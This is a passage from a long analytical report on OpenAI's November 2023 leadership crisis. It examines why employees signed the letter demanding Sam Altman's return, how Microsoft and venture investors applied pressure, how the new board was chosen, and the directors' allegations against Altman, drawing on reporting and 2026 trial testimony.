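From those figures, we can estimate roughly what one employee had at stake. Suppose an engineer has a $2 million equity package, valued at the tender price, that vests evenly over four years. After two years at OpenAI she has earned half of it, and she plans to sell $500,000 in the tender. Suppose also that OpenAI's valuation halves if the board holds out and most people stay, that her equity is worthless if nearly everyone leaves, and that Microsoft would match her future pay but not replace what she had already earned. Leaving aside salary and tax, her position is as follows.

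| Outcome | Cash from the tender | Other equity, earned or still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the tender goes ahead | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| The board holds out and most staff stay | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| The board holds out and she moves to Microsoft with the rest | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| The board holds out, the rest leave and she stays | None | None | None |

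Altman's return is worth between $1 million and $2 million to her, or roughly three to seven years of base salary. That figure would be the same if she thought the board had been right to dismiss him.

The table explains why she would want Altman back, but it does much less to explain why she would sign, because hers is one name among hundreds. If her signature raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $1,000 to $2,000 to her. If she also sees a 5 per cent chance that refusing to sign would later cost her a year's equity, $500,000, avoiding that risk is worth $25,000. The risk to her career is the stronger reason to sign unless she puts the chance of that loss below about 0.4 per cent. Both reasons favour signing, and signing has almost no downside for her, so nobody can tell from her signature which one moved her.

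Some of the people Business Insider interviewed spoke openly about money as a motive. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeats a remark from one who thought Altman was "not the best CEO" but pointed to the millions that staff stood to lose. A handful of anonymous interviews can show that this motive existed, but not how common it was.

### Loyalty and belief in the mission

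The strongest evidence of loyalty is that three senior researchers resigned on the Friday, within hours of the dismissal, before the letter and before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Resigning without knowing what would follow is a far greater sacrifice than signing a letter.

Many more people took a smaller step the next day. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, called Saturday "the night of a hundred hearts" because most OpenAI employees, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman. Microsoft's offer cannot explain those messages either, since Nadella did not announce it until late on Sunday. The threat to the tender could explain some of them, as could real affection or seeing everyone else post.

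Early on Monday several employees, again including Murati, posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". It expresses solidarity with colleagues at least as much as loyalty to Altman. Sohail, summarizing the Business Insider interviews, similarly reports that employees did not have a cult-like relationship with him. An employee could care a lot about keeping a successful team together without caring much about who led it.

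Belief in OpenAI's mission could also lead employees to sign, even if they cared a great deal about checks. By Monday morning, the situation before the dismissal could not be restored. Without reinstatement, it seemed most likely that Altman, Brockman and much of the staff would continue the same work inside Microsoft, where no charity would control it and no board with a duty to humanity could dismiss the person in charge. An employee who wanted advanced AI to stay under a nonprofit's supervision could reasonably conclude that bringing Altman back under new directors would preserve more of that supervision than letting everyone leave. The signers wrote that a new board would "best serve our mission".

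It is hard to tell how many people reasoned like this. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified in 2026 that the mission had attracted her to the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she was concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the kind of safety experience their predecessors had. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness after she had left OpenAI. Still, her testimony suggests that some employees valued the old directors' experience, which the only available figure, 97 per cent, does not show.

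### Fear of being one of the few

Several accounts describe pressure to sign. Some of the employees who spoke to Business Insider said they had felt it. The New Yorker later supported their account, reporting that people who hesitated received imploring calls. Tasha McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." She had not heard the calls herself.

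Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that employees were afraid to go against Altman because they had experienced him retaliating against people who criticised him. In an appeal that Gizmodo published, former employees also said that many of them had kept silent "for fear of repercussions". In a memo he wrote to the independent directors before the dismissal, Sutskever described what he called "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman critical feedback. He said in his deposition that he had not spoken to the colleague who was present at the meetings in question, and much of what he knew about Altman's conduct came from Murati.

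These accounts come mostly from people who opposed Altman or who did not give their names, so they are weak evidence that Altman retaliated. They are stronger evidence that some people expected retaliation, which is enough to affect who signs. Ordinary social pressure could have had the same effect without any threat from Altman, since the signers included most people's managers and the colleagues they sat beside.

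An employee who worried about losing Altman's goodwill had unusually few ways to avoid working under him. If the letter succeeded, he would be her chief executive again. If it failed and she followed her colleagues to Microsoft, he would run the subsidiary she joined. She could avoid him only by finding a job elsewhere or by staying at an OpenAI he did not lead, where her equity could become worthless.

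### How mixed opinions can produce near-unanimity

The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of situation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and each new rioter brings in the next until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

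Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* has signed at one moment, the share willing to sign at the next is *F*(*r*). The total stops rising when *r* = *F*(*r*), because everyone who hasn't signed would need a share larger than *r* to sign first.

The following invented distribution for a company of 770 people ends exactly where OpenAI's count did.

| Group | Employees | Will sign once this share of the staff has signed |
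|---|---|---|
| Want the chief executive back | 154 | 0 per cent |
| Mildly in favour | 231 | 15 per cent |
| Have serious doubts about him | 231 | 45 per cent |
| Privately agree with the board | 131 | 75 per cent |
| Refuse in all circumstances | 23 | Never |

The first 154 people to sign are 20 per cent of the staff, which is enough for the second group to sign too. That brings the total to 385, or 50 per cent. The doubters then sign, bringing it to 616, or 80 per cent, and then the people who agree with the board, bringing it to 747. At this company, all 362 people (47 per cent of the staff) who either have serious doubts about the chief executive or think the directors were right to dismiss him sign the letter demanding his return.

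Granovetter distinguished thresholds from opinions. Someone with a high threshold may warmly support a cause but be cautious, so the labels in the table describe one of many possibilities. The final count would be the same if all 747 signers adored their chief executive.

The order in which people signed might help to tell such companies apart, but OpenAI's public count began too late. It was already about 500 when reporters first saw it, so any early cascade had happened before then, perhaps as early as the public messages of support on Saturday night. The later growth from 500 to 747 could also be explained by people in California waking up. The evidence does show that OpenAI met the model's main condition, because staff could see how many colleagues had signed and respond to the number within minutes.

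### A threat that cost nothing to make

The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and two sentences later that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. Even the firmer wording did not commit anyone to leaving, because signers did not have to hand in notice, set a date or accept a contract.

A threat like this is weak evidence of who would carry it out, because people who mean it and people who don't have the same reason to make it. Suppose that 30 per cent of a company's staff are willing to leave. If signing commits nobody to anything and 97 per cent of both groups sign, a randomly chosen signer is 30 per cent likely to be willing to leave, the same as any other employee. If signing instead means handing in notice, perhaps 90 per cent of the willing would sign, along with 10 per cent of the others. Signers would then make up 34 per cent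 of the staff (27 per cent who are willing to leave and 7 per cent who are not), and about 79 per cent of them would be willing to leave. Requiring notice would produce far fewer signatures, but each would be much better evidence that the signer was willing to leave.

Interviews after Altman's return suggest that many signers did not want to leave. "It was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked," a former employee who was still in touch with current staff told Business Insider, according to DailyAI. One current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and described it as the slowest of the large technology companies. Staff also had financial reasons to stay. Microsoft had agreed to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would make up for the equity staff would lose by leaving.

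However, employees who were bluffing about joining Microsoft might well have left OpenAI for another company, or a new one, if Altman had not returned. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described a feeding frenzy led by Nadella and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Benioff offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI start-up Inflection invited them to "come run with us".

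The threat could work even if most of the signers didn't mean it. An AI company depends heavily on a small number of researchers who understand its largest models, and three of them had already left. If a tenth of the signers had followed, OpenAI would have lost about 75 more people, and the directors could not know in advance which ones. The Irish Times reported on the Monday that the board was prepared to test whether staff would really quit, but the board gave way the next day, before anyone could find out.

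### Why Sutskever signed

Sutskever's views are the best documented of any signer's, and they differ from what an outsider would infer from his signature. Before the vote, he wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He told lawyers in 2025 that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

Sutskever misjudged the staff badly. The Wall Street Journal had reported that he was astounded by their reaction because he had expected them to cheer. He corrected this in his deposition, saying that he had not expected them to cheer, but nor had he expected them "to feel strongly either way". As chief scientist, he had far better information about his colleagues than any outside director. Staff may have been more devoted to Altman than he realised, or many of them may have had no strong feelings until the tender offer was in doubt,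 executives were warning of collapse and colleagues had begun to take sides. In the second case, they had no settled opinion for him to discover beforehand.

Sutskever was also slow to learn what was happening. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his trial testimony that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff. The Irish Times reported that employees, meanwhile, were pressing him to change his position. On Sunday night he was still telling them that Altman would not be back. By Monday morning he had signed the letter and posted an apology that said, "I never intended to harm OpenAI."

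His explanation at the trial was that he had wanted to save the company. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that he signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* adds that he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. (The local television report by Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, attaches the phrase to the dismissal instead, but the Observer's version fits better with his fear that the company would otherwise be destroyed.)

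Money may have played a part, although Sutskever said under oath that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been worried about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth at the time. At the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, so he has gained enormously from OpenAI's survival and would have had an obvious reason to play down the motive. But he had voted for the removal while he held equity and the tender was still open, which someone guided mainly by money would have been unlikely to do.

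He did not withdraw his criticism of Altman, and in May 2026 he testified that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the safe development of AGI. He regretted the consequences of the removal. He had thought Altman should go, but came to think OpenAI would not survive without him.

Murati's case is similar. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", and he said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. She accepted the interim chief executive post on Friday, declared support for Altman on Saturday and signed the letter on Monday.

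### The letter as evidence about checks

Sutskever and Murati were only two people out of 747, and as senior executives they were not typical. But their cases show that someone could have serious complaints about Altman, help build the case against him, and still sign a demand for his return. Any estimate of how many employees opposed checks on their chief executive has to allow for the possibility that some signers whose private views nobody recorded were like them.

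If a signature is weak evidence that someone would really have resigned, it is also weak evidence that they cared about the letter's demand for independent directors. Employees could not vote on each demand separately. Someone who wanted Altman back with no conditions, someone who wanted better directors with the power to dismiss him, and someone who just wanted the tender offer to close could all have signed without misrepresenting their views very much. To tell them apart, a pollster would have had to ask at least three questions in private: whether OpenAI's board should be able to dismiss its chief executive, whether these directors should stay, and whether Altman should return before anyone had investigated the allegations.

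The letter is much better evidence of how employees behave under certain conditions than of what they believe. At OpenAI, a large share of employees' wealth depended on a sale that was weeks from closing, a rich company had offered to hire them all together, and each could see how many others had signed. Under those conditions, nearly the whole staff backed a dismissed chief executive in less than a day, including people who had worked to remove him. A board elsewhere that faces the same conditions should expect a similar response, even if many of its employees would say in a poll that they support strong oversight.

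The letter is almost no evidence of whether employees would have supported milder checks on Altman. Nobody had offered them an outside investigation instead of the dismissal, a limit on his powers, or a delay until the directors could show their evidence. By Monday they had to choose between the board that had dismissed him and the promise of a new board that would bring him back.

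## How Microsoft and the venture investors applied pressure

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on Altman's dismissal, and neither did the venture firms that had bought stakes in the company. Their legal rights were of little use that weekend, so they relied on what OpenAI's staff and directors stood to lose. The employees who signed the staff letter threatened to join a Microsoft subsidiary that Satya Nadella had announced only hours earlier.

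### What the contracts allowed

Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI three times before the crisis. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, gives the terms: $1 billion in 2019 for a share of profits up to $20 billion, $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion, and $10 billion in January 2023 for up to $60 billion. These limits total $92 billion, the same figure Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set as a target, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

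Microsoft also had a right to block certain decisions. GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 of the lawsuit's documents, describes an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that lists some of these "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, the investors who didn't run the business, with votes weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent of the total, so none of these decisions could be made without its consent.

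Dismissing a chief executive may destroy the value of an investor's stake, but unlike a merger or a change of structure, it does not alter what the investor legally owns. Microsoft held its approval rights as a partner in the commercial company, while the four directors acted as the board of the charity that controlled it, whose bylaws let them remove officers without anyone else's approval. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on its investments, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI.

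According to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report on Nadella's trial testimony, Microsoft had a right to take part in major decisions that affected its commercial use of OpenAI's technology. A lawyer might have argued that suddenly removing the chief executive was such a decision. Nadella made a less legalistic complaint at the trial. He thought a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

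During the weekend, the directors also held brief talks about merging with Anthropic. Microsoft could probably have vetoed a merger, which was on the 2019 list. OpenAI had since moved its investors into a new company, but the approval rights had evidently survived the move, since Wetter testified that they covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The talks ended before the rights were tested.

The venture firms had less leverage than Microsoft. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) lists Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and a16z as investors. Most of them had invested in April 2023, in a $300 million share purchase that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The purchase gave them a place in the order in which OpenAI would pay out any profits, but no control over the company.

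### An employer for the whole staff

Microsoft learned of the dismissal when Mira Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign.

Messages described by GeekWire show how quickly Microsoft prepared a place for people leaving OpenAI. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he could talk. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella asked him to ring afterwards and added, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening, Nadella sent him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and most senior lawyer, and Altman replied "kk." Smith wrote that his team had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named for "responsible artificial intelligence",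 and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

Microsoft therefore had its alternative ready the night before Sunday's negotiations at OpenAI's offices, which Nadella mediated. Altman went into those talks knowing that Nadella was prepared to set up a new business for him if they failed. He could insist that the directors resign because he had much less to lose from a breakdown than they did.

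Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in his deposition. The money would have matched employees' pay and unvested equity. It averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although large holdings among senior staff probably account for much of that. The total was nearly twice what Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI. Employees who doubted Microsoft's verbal promise to match their pay may have underestimated how much it was ready to spend.

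The investors most clearly applied pressure through Microsoft's job offer. Nadella announced late on Sunday that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft, and the company made it known that other OpenAI staff could follow. Helen Toner testified that the offer to hire everyone changed the board's calculus, according to California Insider. Other companies were also trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers that weekend, but Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and owned the supercomputers that trained its models, so a team that moved there could have carried on with much the same work.

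Nadella described the offer as defensive. In his deposition, he said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for its members to join a competitor. At the trial, he said he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. He also denied that Microsoft had pressured the board to bring Altman back, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. That denial is hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report from the time, cited by Mollman (2023) in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, which said Microsoft was among the investors working to reinstate him. Regardless of Nadella's intent, an offer that lets a company's entire staff leave together puts pressure on its directors.

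### Computing power

OpenAI relied entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis, and the chips it would have needed to move elsewhere were in short supply worldwide. On the Saturday, Forbes reported that investors planned to join with Microsoft in threatening to withhold computing power. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) repeated the story, which rested on anonymous sources.

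This threat has only been reported, and it appears in none of the messages that GeekWire describes. Microsoft would also have had trouble carrying it out. Under the 2019 agreement it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing, so cutting off the service might have been a breach of contract. Microsoft had also built OpenAI's models into its own office software and sold access to them through its cloud business. Cutting off OpenAI would have let down the customers for these products, whom Nadella was assuring during the crisis that their services would continue. He testified that he had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported from the trial.

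Any plan for OpenAI without Altman required years of cooperation from Microsoft, including supercomputers it had yet to build, so the directors did not need a threat to know that they depended on Microsoft.

### Future funding

Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI, but the prospect of its future funding had helped set the company's priorities before the crisis. Murati's notes from 2022, which lawyers asked her about in her deposition, record that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify their next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

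Investors had less need to make an explicit threat in November 2023. The funding at immediate risk was Thrive's tender offer, which would have paid employees, not OpenAI. If Thrive walked away, employees would be the first to lose money, and they could then turn on the board. Stern (2025) identifies the tender as Thrive's main source of leverage in *The New World*, a profile of the firm's founder, Joshua Kushner. There is no public record of Microsoft threatening to withhold money during the crisis.

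### Lawsuits

Some venture firms considered suing the directors. Two people with direct knowledge of the talks told Mathews on Monday 20 November that the firms were still exploring legal action, and one expected several of them to share the cost. Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster* cites a similar Reuters report, which said investors feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Stern writes that Thrive was reportedly preparing class actions to block the board from acting. The investors let the possibility of a suit become public, but none is known to have been filed before the board gave way.

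Mathews reported that it was unclear what the investors would likely allege in a lawsuit. They had accepted terms that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. But even a weak lawsuit can be unpleasant for the people it names. The three independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they faced the prospect of years of litigation with nothing to gain financially from holding out.

### Backing for a new company

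Altman and Brockman began planning a new AI company on Friday night and were pitching it to investors by Saturday, according to a New York Times report that Oreskovic summarised. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, said publicly on Sunday night that he was ready to fund them. His statement showed the directors, and any employee thinking of leaving, that Altman would not be short of money.

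Microsoft removed that option almost immediately by hiring both men. Shontell counted the venture firms among the biggest losers from the hire, because they could not invest in a research group inside Microsoft and their stakes in OpenAI might now be worthless. Microsoft and the venture firms had wanted the same thing on Saturday, but their interests had diverged by Monday morning. Microsoft could accept having Altman either in-house or back at OpenAI, while the venture firms needed him back at OpenAI and kept pushing for his return. Beltran (2023) wrote on Tuesday that they were doing so to preserve their investment.

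### Thrive and the other venture firms

One person involved said the venture firms' campaign had been in the works "since the minute" of the dismissal, according to a report republished as Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*. Thrive and Sequoia were in touch with both Microsoft and Altman over the weekend, and the options under discussion included removing the board. Bloomberg named Tiger Global as another firm working for Altman's return. Little else is public about what Sequoia and Tiger did.

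Far more is known about Thrive, which Stern says had committed about $700 million to OpenAI by then. Kushner told Stern that when he learned of the dismissal, "we just immediately went to war." The firm's partners kept a video call running for five days, and Altman recalled that Kushner did not leave his hotel room for 72 hours. Stern also describes Thrive using its contacts at Microsoft, pressuring other investors and shaping press coverage. This part of his account is weaker because Kushner refused to discuss the details and Stern says he relied mainly on published sources.

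Stern also writes that Thrive concluded the board's accusations against Altman were baseless. It is hard to see how the firm could have known this. The directors had not explained publicly what Altman had been less than candid about, and Sutskever had sent his 52-page memo only to the independent directors. Thrive may have had good reasons to trust Altman, whom Kushner had known for more than a decade. But it began fighting the board within hours, before it could have examined the board's case.

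Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, remembered a gentler Kushner. He told Shontell (2023), in *The rise of Joshua Kushner*, that he phoned Kushner within an hour of hearing the news, expecting a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how Lightcap was and what he could do to help. The two then spoke around the clock for five days. Both accounts may be accurate, since an investor can be kind to a company's managers while fighting its directors. Lightcap's account also shows how quickly the executives and investors began working together. While he talked to Kushner, Murati was dealing with Nadella, so the directors were trying to run OpenAI through executives who were in constant contact with the people trying to reverse their decision.

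Thrive was one of several significant outside investors with a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, though Stern suggests it was the only one. Khosla, Sequoia and Tiger also had stakes to protect, and Nadella testified that moving the team to Microsoft was not his first choice.

### Screening the new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, as a deal came closer, Altman asked Nadella and Scott who they thought should join OpenAI's new board. Nadella later added Smith to the conversation. The court released their messages with most of the names blacked out, and a fuller version became public when Nadella testified in May 2026. GeekWire published the names.

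The Microsoft executives objected to three board candidates, including Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist. Scott's answer on Greene was a "strong strong no". He had suggested Gordon before Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI.

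Smith raised the third objection, which was to Larry Summers. Altman had proposed a board of Summers, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. "Your future would be decided by Larry," Smith warned him, adding that Summers was smart but "so mercurial" and that the plan was too risky. Smith seems to have reasoned that Summers would have the deciding vote if Taylor supported Altman but D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, did not. This is the clearest sign in the published messages that a Microsoft executive was judging a proposed director by what he might do to Altman.

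Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he would accept Summers, and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board.

Microsoft had less success at first with its own candidates. Its executives suggested more than a dozen people, most of them current or former company executives, and none was on the three-person board that OpenAI announced that night. One of Nadella's choices, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, became a director the following March. Nadella pointed out at the trial that Altman had started the discussion and that the board had been free to ignore him. Both points are fair, but Altman badly needed Microsoft's support and had good reason to take its objections seriously. GeekWire called Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto", which describes what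 happened with Greene and Gordon better than what happened with Summers.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. He answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity", who would make sure OpenAI did not "blow up".

Microsoft did not get a seat on the new board, although Oreskovic had relayed a report on Sunday that one was planned. At the end of November, OpenAI gave it a non-voting observer position instead. An observer can attend meetings and read the board's papers, so Microsoft would have been much less likely to learn of another dismissal only minutes beforehand, but it could not have voted against one. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress for it to leave. Competition authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States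 were then examining its relationship with OpenAI, which gave it another good reason to do so.

### Opposing a check or protecting an asset

In interviews on Monday 20 November, Nadella said that he was open to Altman and his colleagues either joining Microsoft or returning to OpenAI, and that OpenAI's governance had to change. When Altman returned, Nadella welcomed the new board as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Given the messages, these statements look sincere but incomplete. Microsoft had spent $13 billion on a company that could dismiss its chief executive without consulting Microsoft, so it would naturally want steadier directors. It also wanted directors without ties to Google or Amazon, which has little to do with how well they would supervise Altman.

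Most of the evidence suggests that the investors were protecting an asset. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders, and that he had wanted to protect the investment and fight for it. In his first public response, he supported Murati, the board's chosen successor. He later ranked the possible outcomes by where OpenAI's people would end up. The split between Microsoft and the venture firms also fits this explanation. Microsoft, with its licence and its new subsidiary, was ready to let Altman leave OpenAI, while firms whose only asset was a claim on OpenAI's profits talked about suing.

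Microsoft also accepted a board that could dismiss Altman again. It did not ask for a veto over the chief executive's dismissal in any of the messages GeekWire describes, and it went along with Summers and D'Angelo as directors. An investor determined to prevent any board from dismissing Altman would have fought harder on both points. Musk's lawyers chose these documents to support a case that Microsoft had too much influence over OpenAI, so they had no reason to leave out anything more damaging.

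If a dismissal made OpenAI's collapse 10 percentage points more likely, it would cost Microsoft an expected $1.3 billion of the money it had invested, or $9.2 billion measured against its target return. Even an investor who strongly approved of independent boards would be tempted to intervene to avoid a loss that large. If most of a company's value seems likely to leave with one person, investors have a financial reason to protect that person's job. The venture firms wanted the directors removed as well as Altman reinstated, presumably because directors who had dismissed him once could do it again.

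The motive matters for predicting what investors will do elsewhere. Investors who dislike checks would probably resist any board with real power over a chief executive. Investors who are protecting their investment would probably accept a dismissal that leaves the staff and product in place, and might welcome one if the chief executive were damaging the company. Nadella's initial support for Murati suggests that Microsoft might have tolerated the removal if OpenAI's employees had stayed at work.

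### How the investors and staff strengthened each other

The staff letter and the investors' campaign were too closely connected to treat as separate verdicts on the board. The signers' threat to leave was convincing because Microsoft had offered to take them all. That offer meant they could move as a team and keep working under Altman, instead of several hundred people each looking for a new job and wondering whether the others were really going. The investors were also behind the tender offer that gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, and one venture firm may have helped draft the letter.

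The employees also influenced Microsoft. Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because OpenAI's employees were planning to quit en masse, and Scott's email about the "whole horde" supports his account. If nobody had been willing to leave, Microsoft RAI Inc. would have been an empty company, and the directors could have ignored it.

This affects how strongly the two events support the view that people with a stake in AI companies generally punish checks on a chief executive. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' campaign was three times as likely if this view is true as if it is false, and that the same holds for the staff letter. If the two events were independent, the ratios would multiply to nine, and someone who began with even odds would end up 90 per cent confident in the view. But if the letter was about equally likely either way once Microsoft had made its offer and the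 tender was in danger, its ratio would be close to one, the combined ratio would stay near three, and the same person should be only about 75 per cent confident.

The investors influenced the staff's behaviour least on Friday. Three researchers resigned that night, and others told Altman and Brockman that they would follow, before Nadella had mentioned his idea to Altman. By the time 747 people had signed the letter on Monday, Microsoft had offered them jobs.

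## Whether a better explained and prepared removal would have held

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. The examples have since come out in interviews, a book and sworn testimony. They make it possible to judge whether a fuller explanation might have kept staff and investors from turning on the board, and what else the directors could have prepared without losing the vote.

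### The case against Altman

Sutskever set out much of the case in the 52-page memo he wrote for the three independent directors. On the first page he accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". In his deposition he recalled that he had already raised these complaints with the directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

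Some of Sutskever's complaints were about dishonesty and others about poor management. He wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Keach Hagey's reporting, that Altman had promised each of them control of OpenAI's research, and that the company lost months of work as a result. Sutskever also blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to run all of the research and have Brockman fired. Few boards would dismiss a chief executive for that kind of indecision.

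The independent directors also had complaints. In a deposition quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision to remove Altman. The table lists them, along with Altman's ownership of OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, which Toner described in her own deposition. The joint safety board was a committee that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review models before release.

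| Allegation against Altman | Who could vouch for it in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT | The directors |
| He told the board that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one | The directors heard the claim, and Toner found out that it was wrong |
| He did not tell the board about a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped the safety board's review | The directors knew that he had not told them |
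| He claimed McCauley had said that Toner should leave the board | Sutskever heard the claim, and McCauley could deny it |
| He delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board | The directors |
| He claimed the legal department had exempted a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review | Murati, who had screenshots |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the start-up fund | The directors |

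Toner also described what she saw as attempts to weaken the board. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because a Quora product used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was too large only if someone was closely involved with a company training rival models, and Quora did not train any. Brockman then offered a different reason. Toner concluded that the two men wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively. She testified that Altman had also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the election campaign of Will Hurd, whom he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when the three independent directors objected.

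Part-time directors get most of their information from the chief executive, so they can do little to supervise him if they cannot trust what he says. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, and that it may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but his view of a board's job is fairly conventional.

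Some of the allegations are stronger than others. In the dispute over adding a safety expert to the board, the directors had considered researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience. He was entitled to prefer other candidates, but the deadlock also kept the board from gaining a director he had not chosen. Shivon Zilis, who left the board before the crisis, supported the complaint about ChatGPT. She testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Toner's reaction was milder. She said she was used to the board being poorly informed, so the release had not surprised her.

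Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so" before changing it to a plain yes, Quartz reported. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered him little justification for it. He has said that he owned the start-up fund only temporarily, for tax reasons, and did not benefit from it. When The Verge (2026) asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he replied that the directors could answer that better. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whom to believe.

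Altman's accusers had motives too. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had lost them their board seats. Sutskever had a personal grievance, since the quarrel involving Pachocki was partly about Sutskever's own authority. But he also put a fortune at risk when he voted. Heath infers from a text exchange between Altman, Nadella and Brad Lightcap that Sutskever's vested equity was then worth about $4 billion.

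### What the directors had checked

In its announcement, the board said it had reached its decision through "a deliberative review process". Under oath, Sutskever called that process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters".

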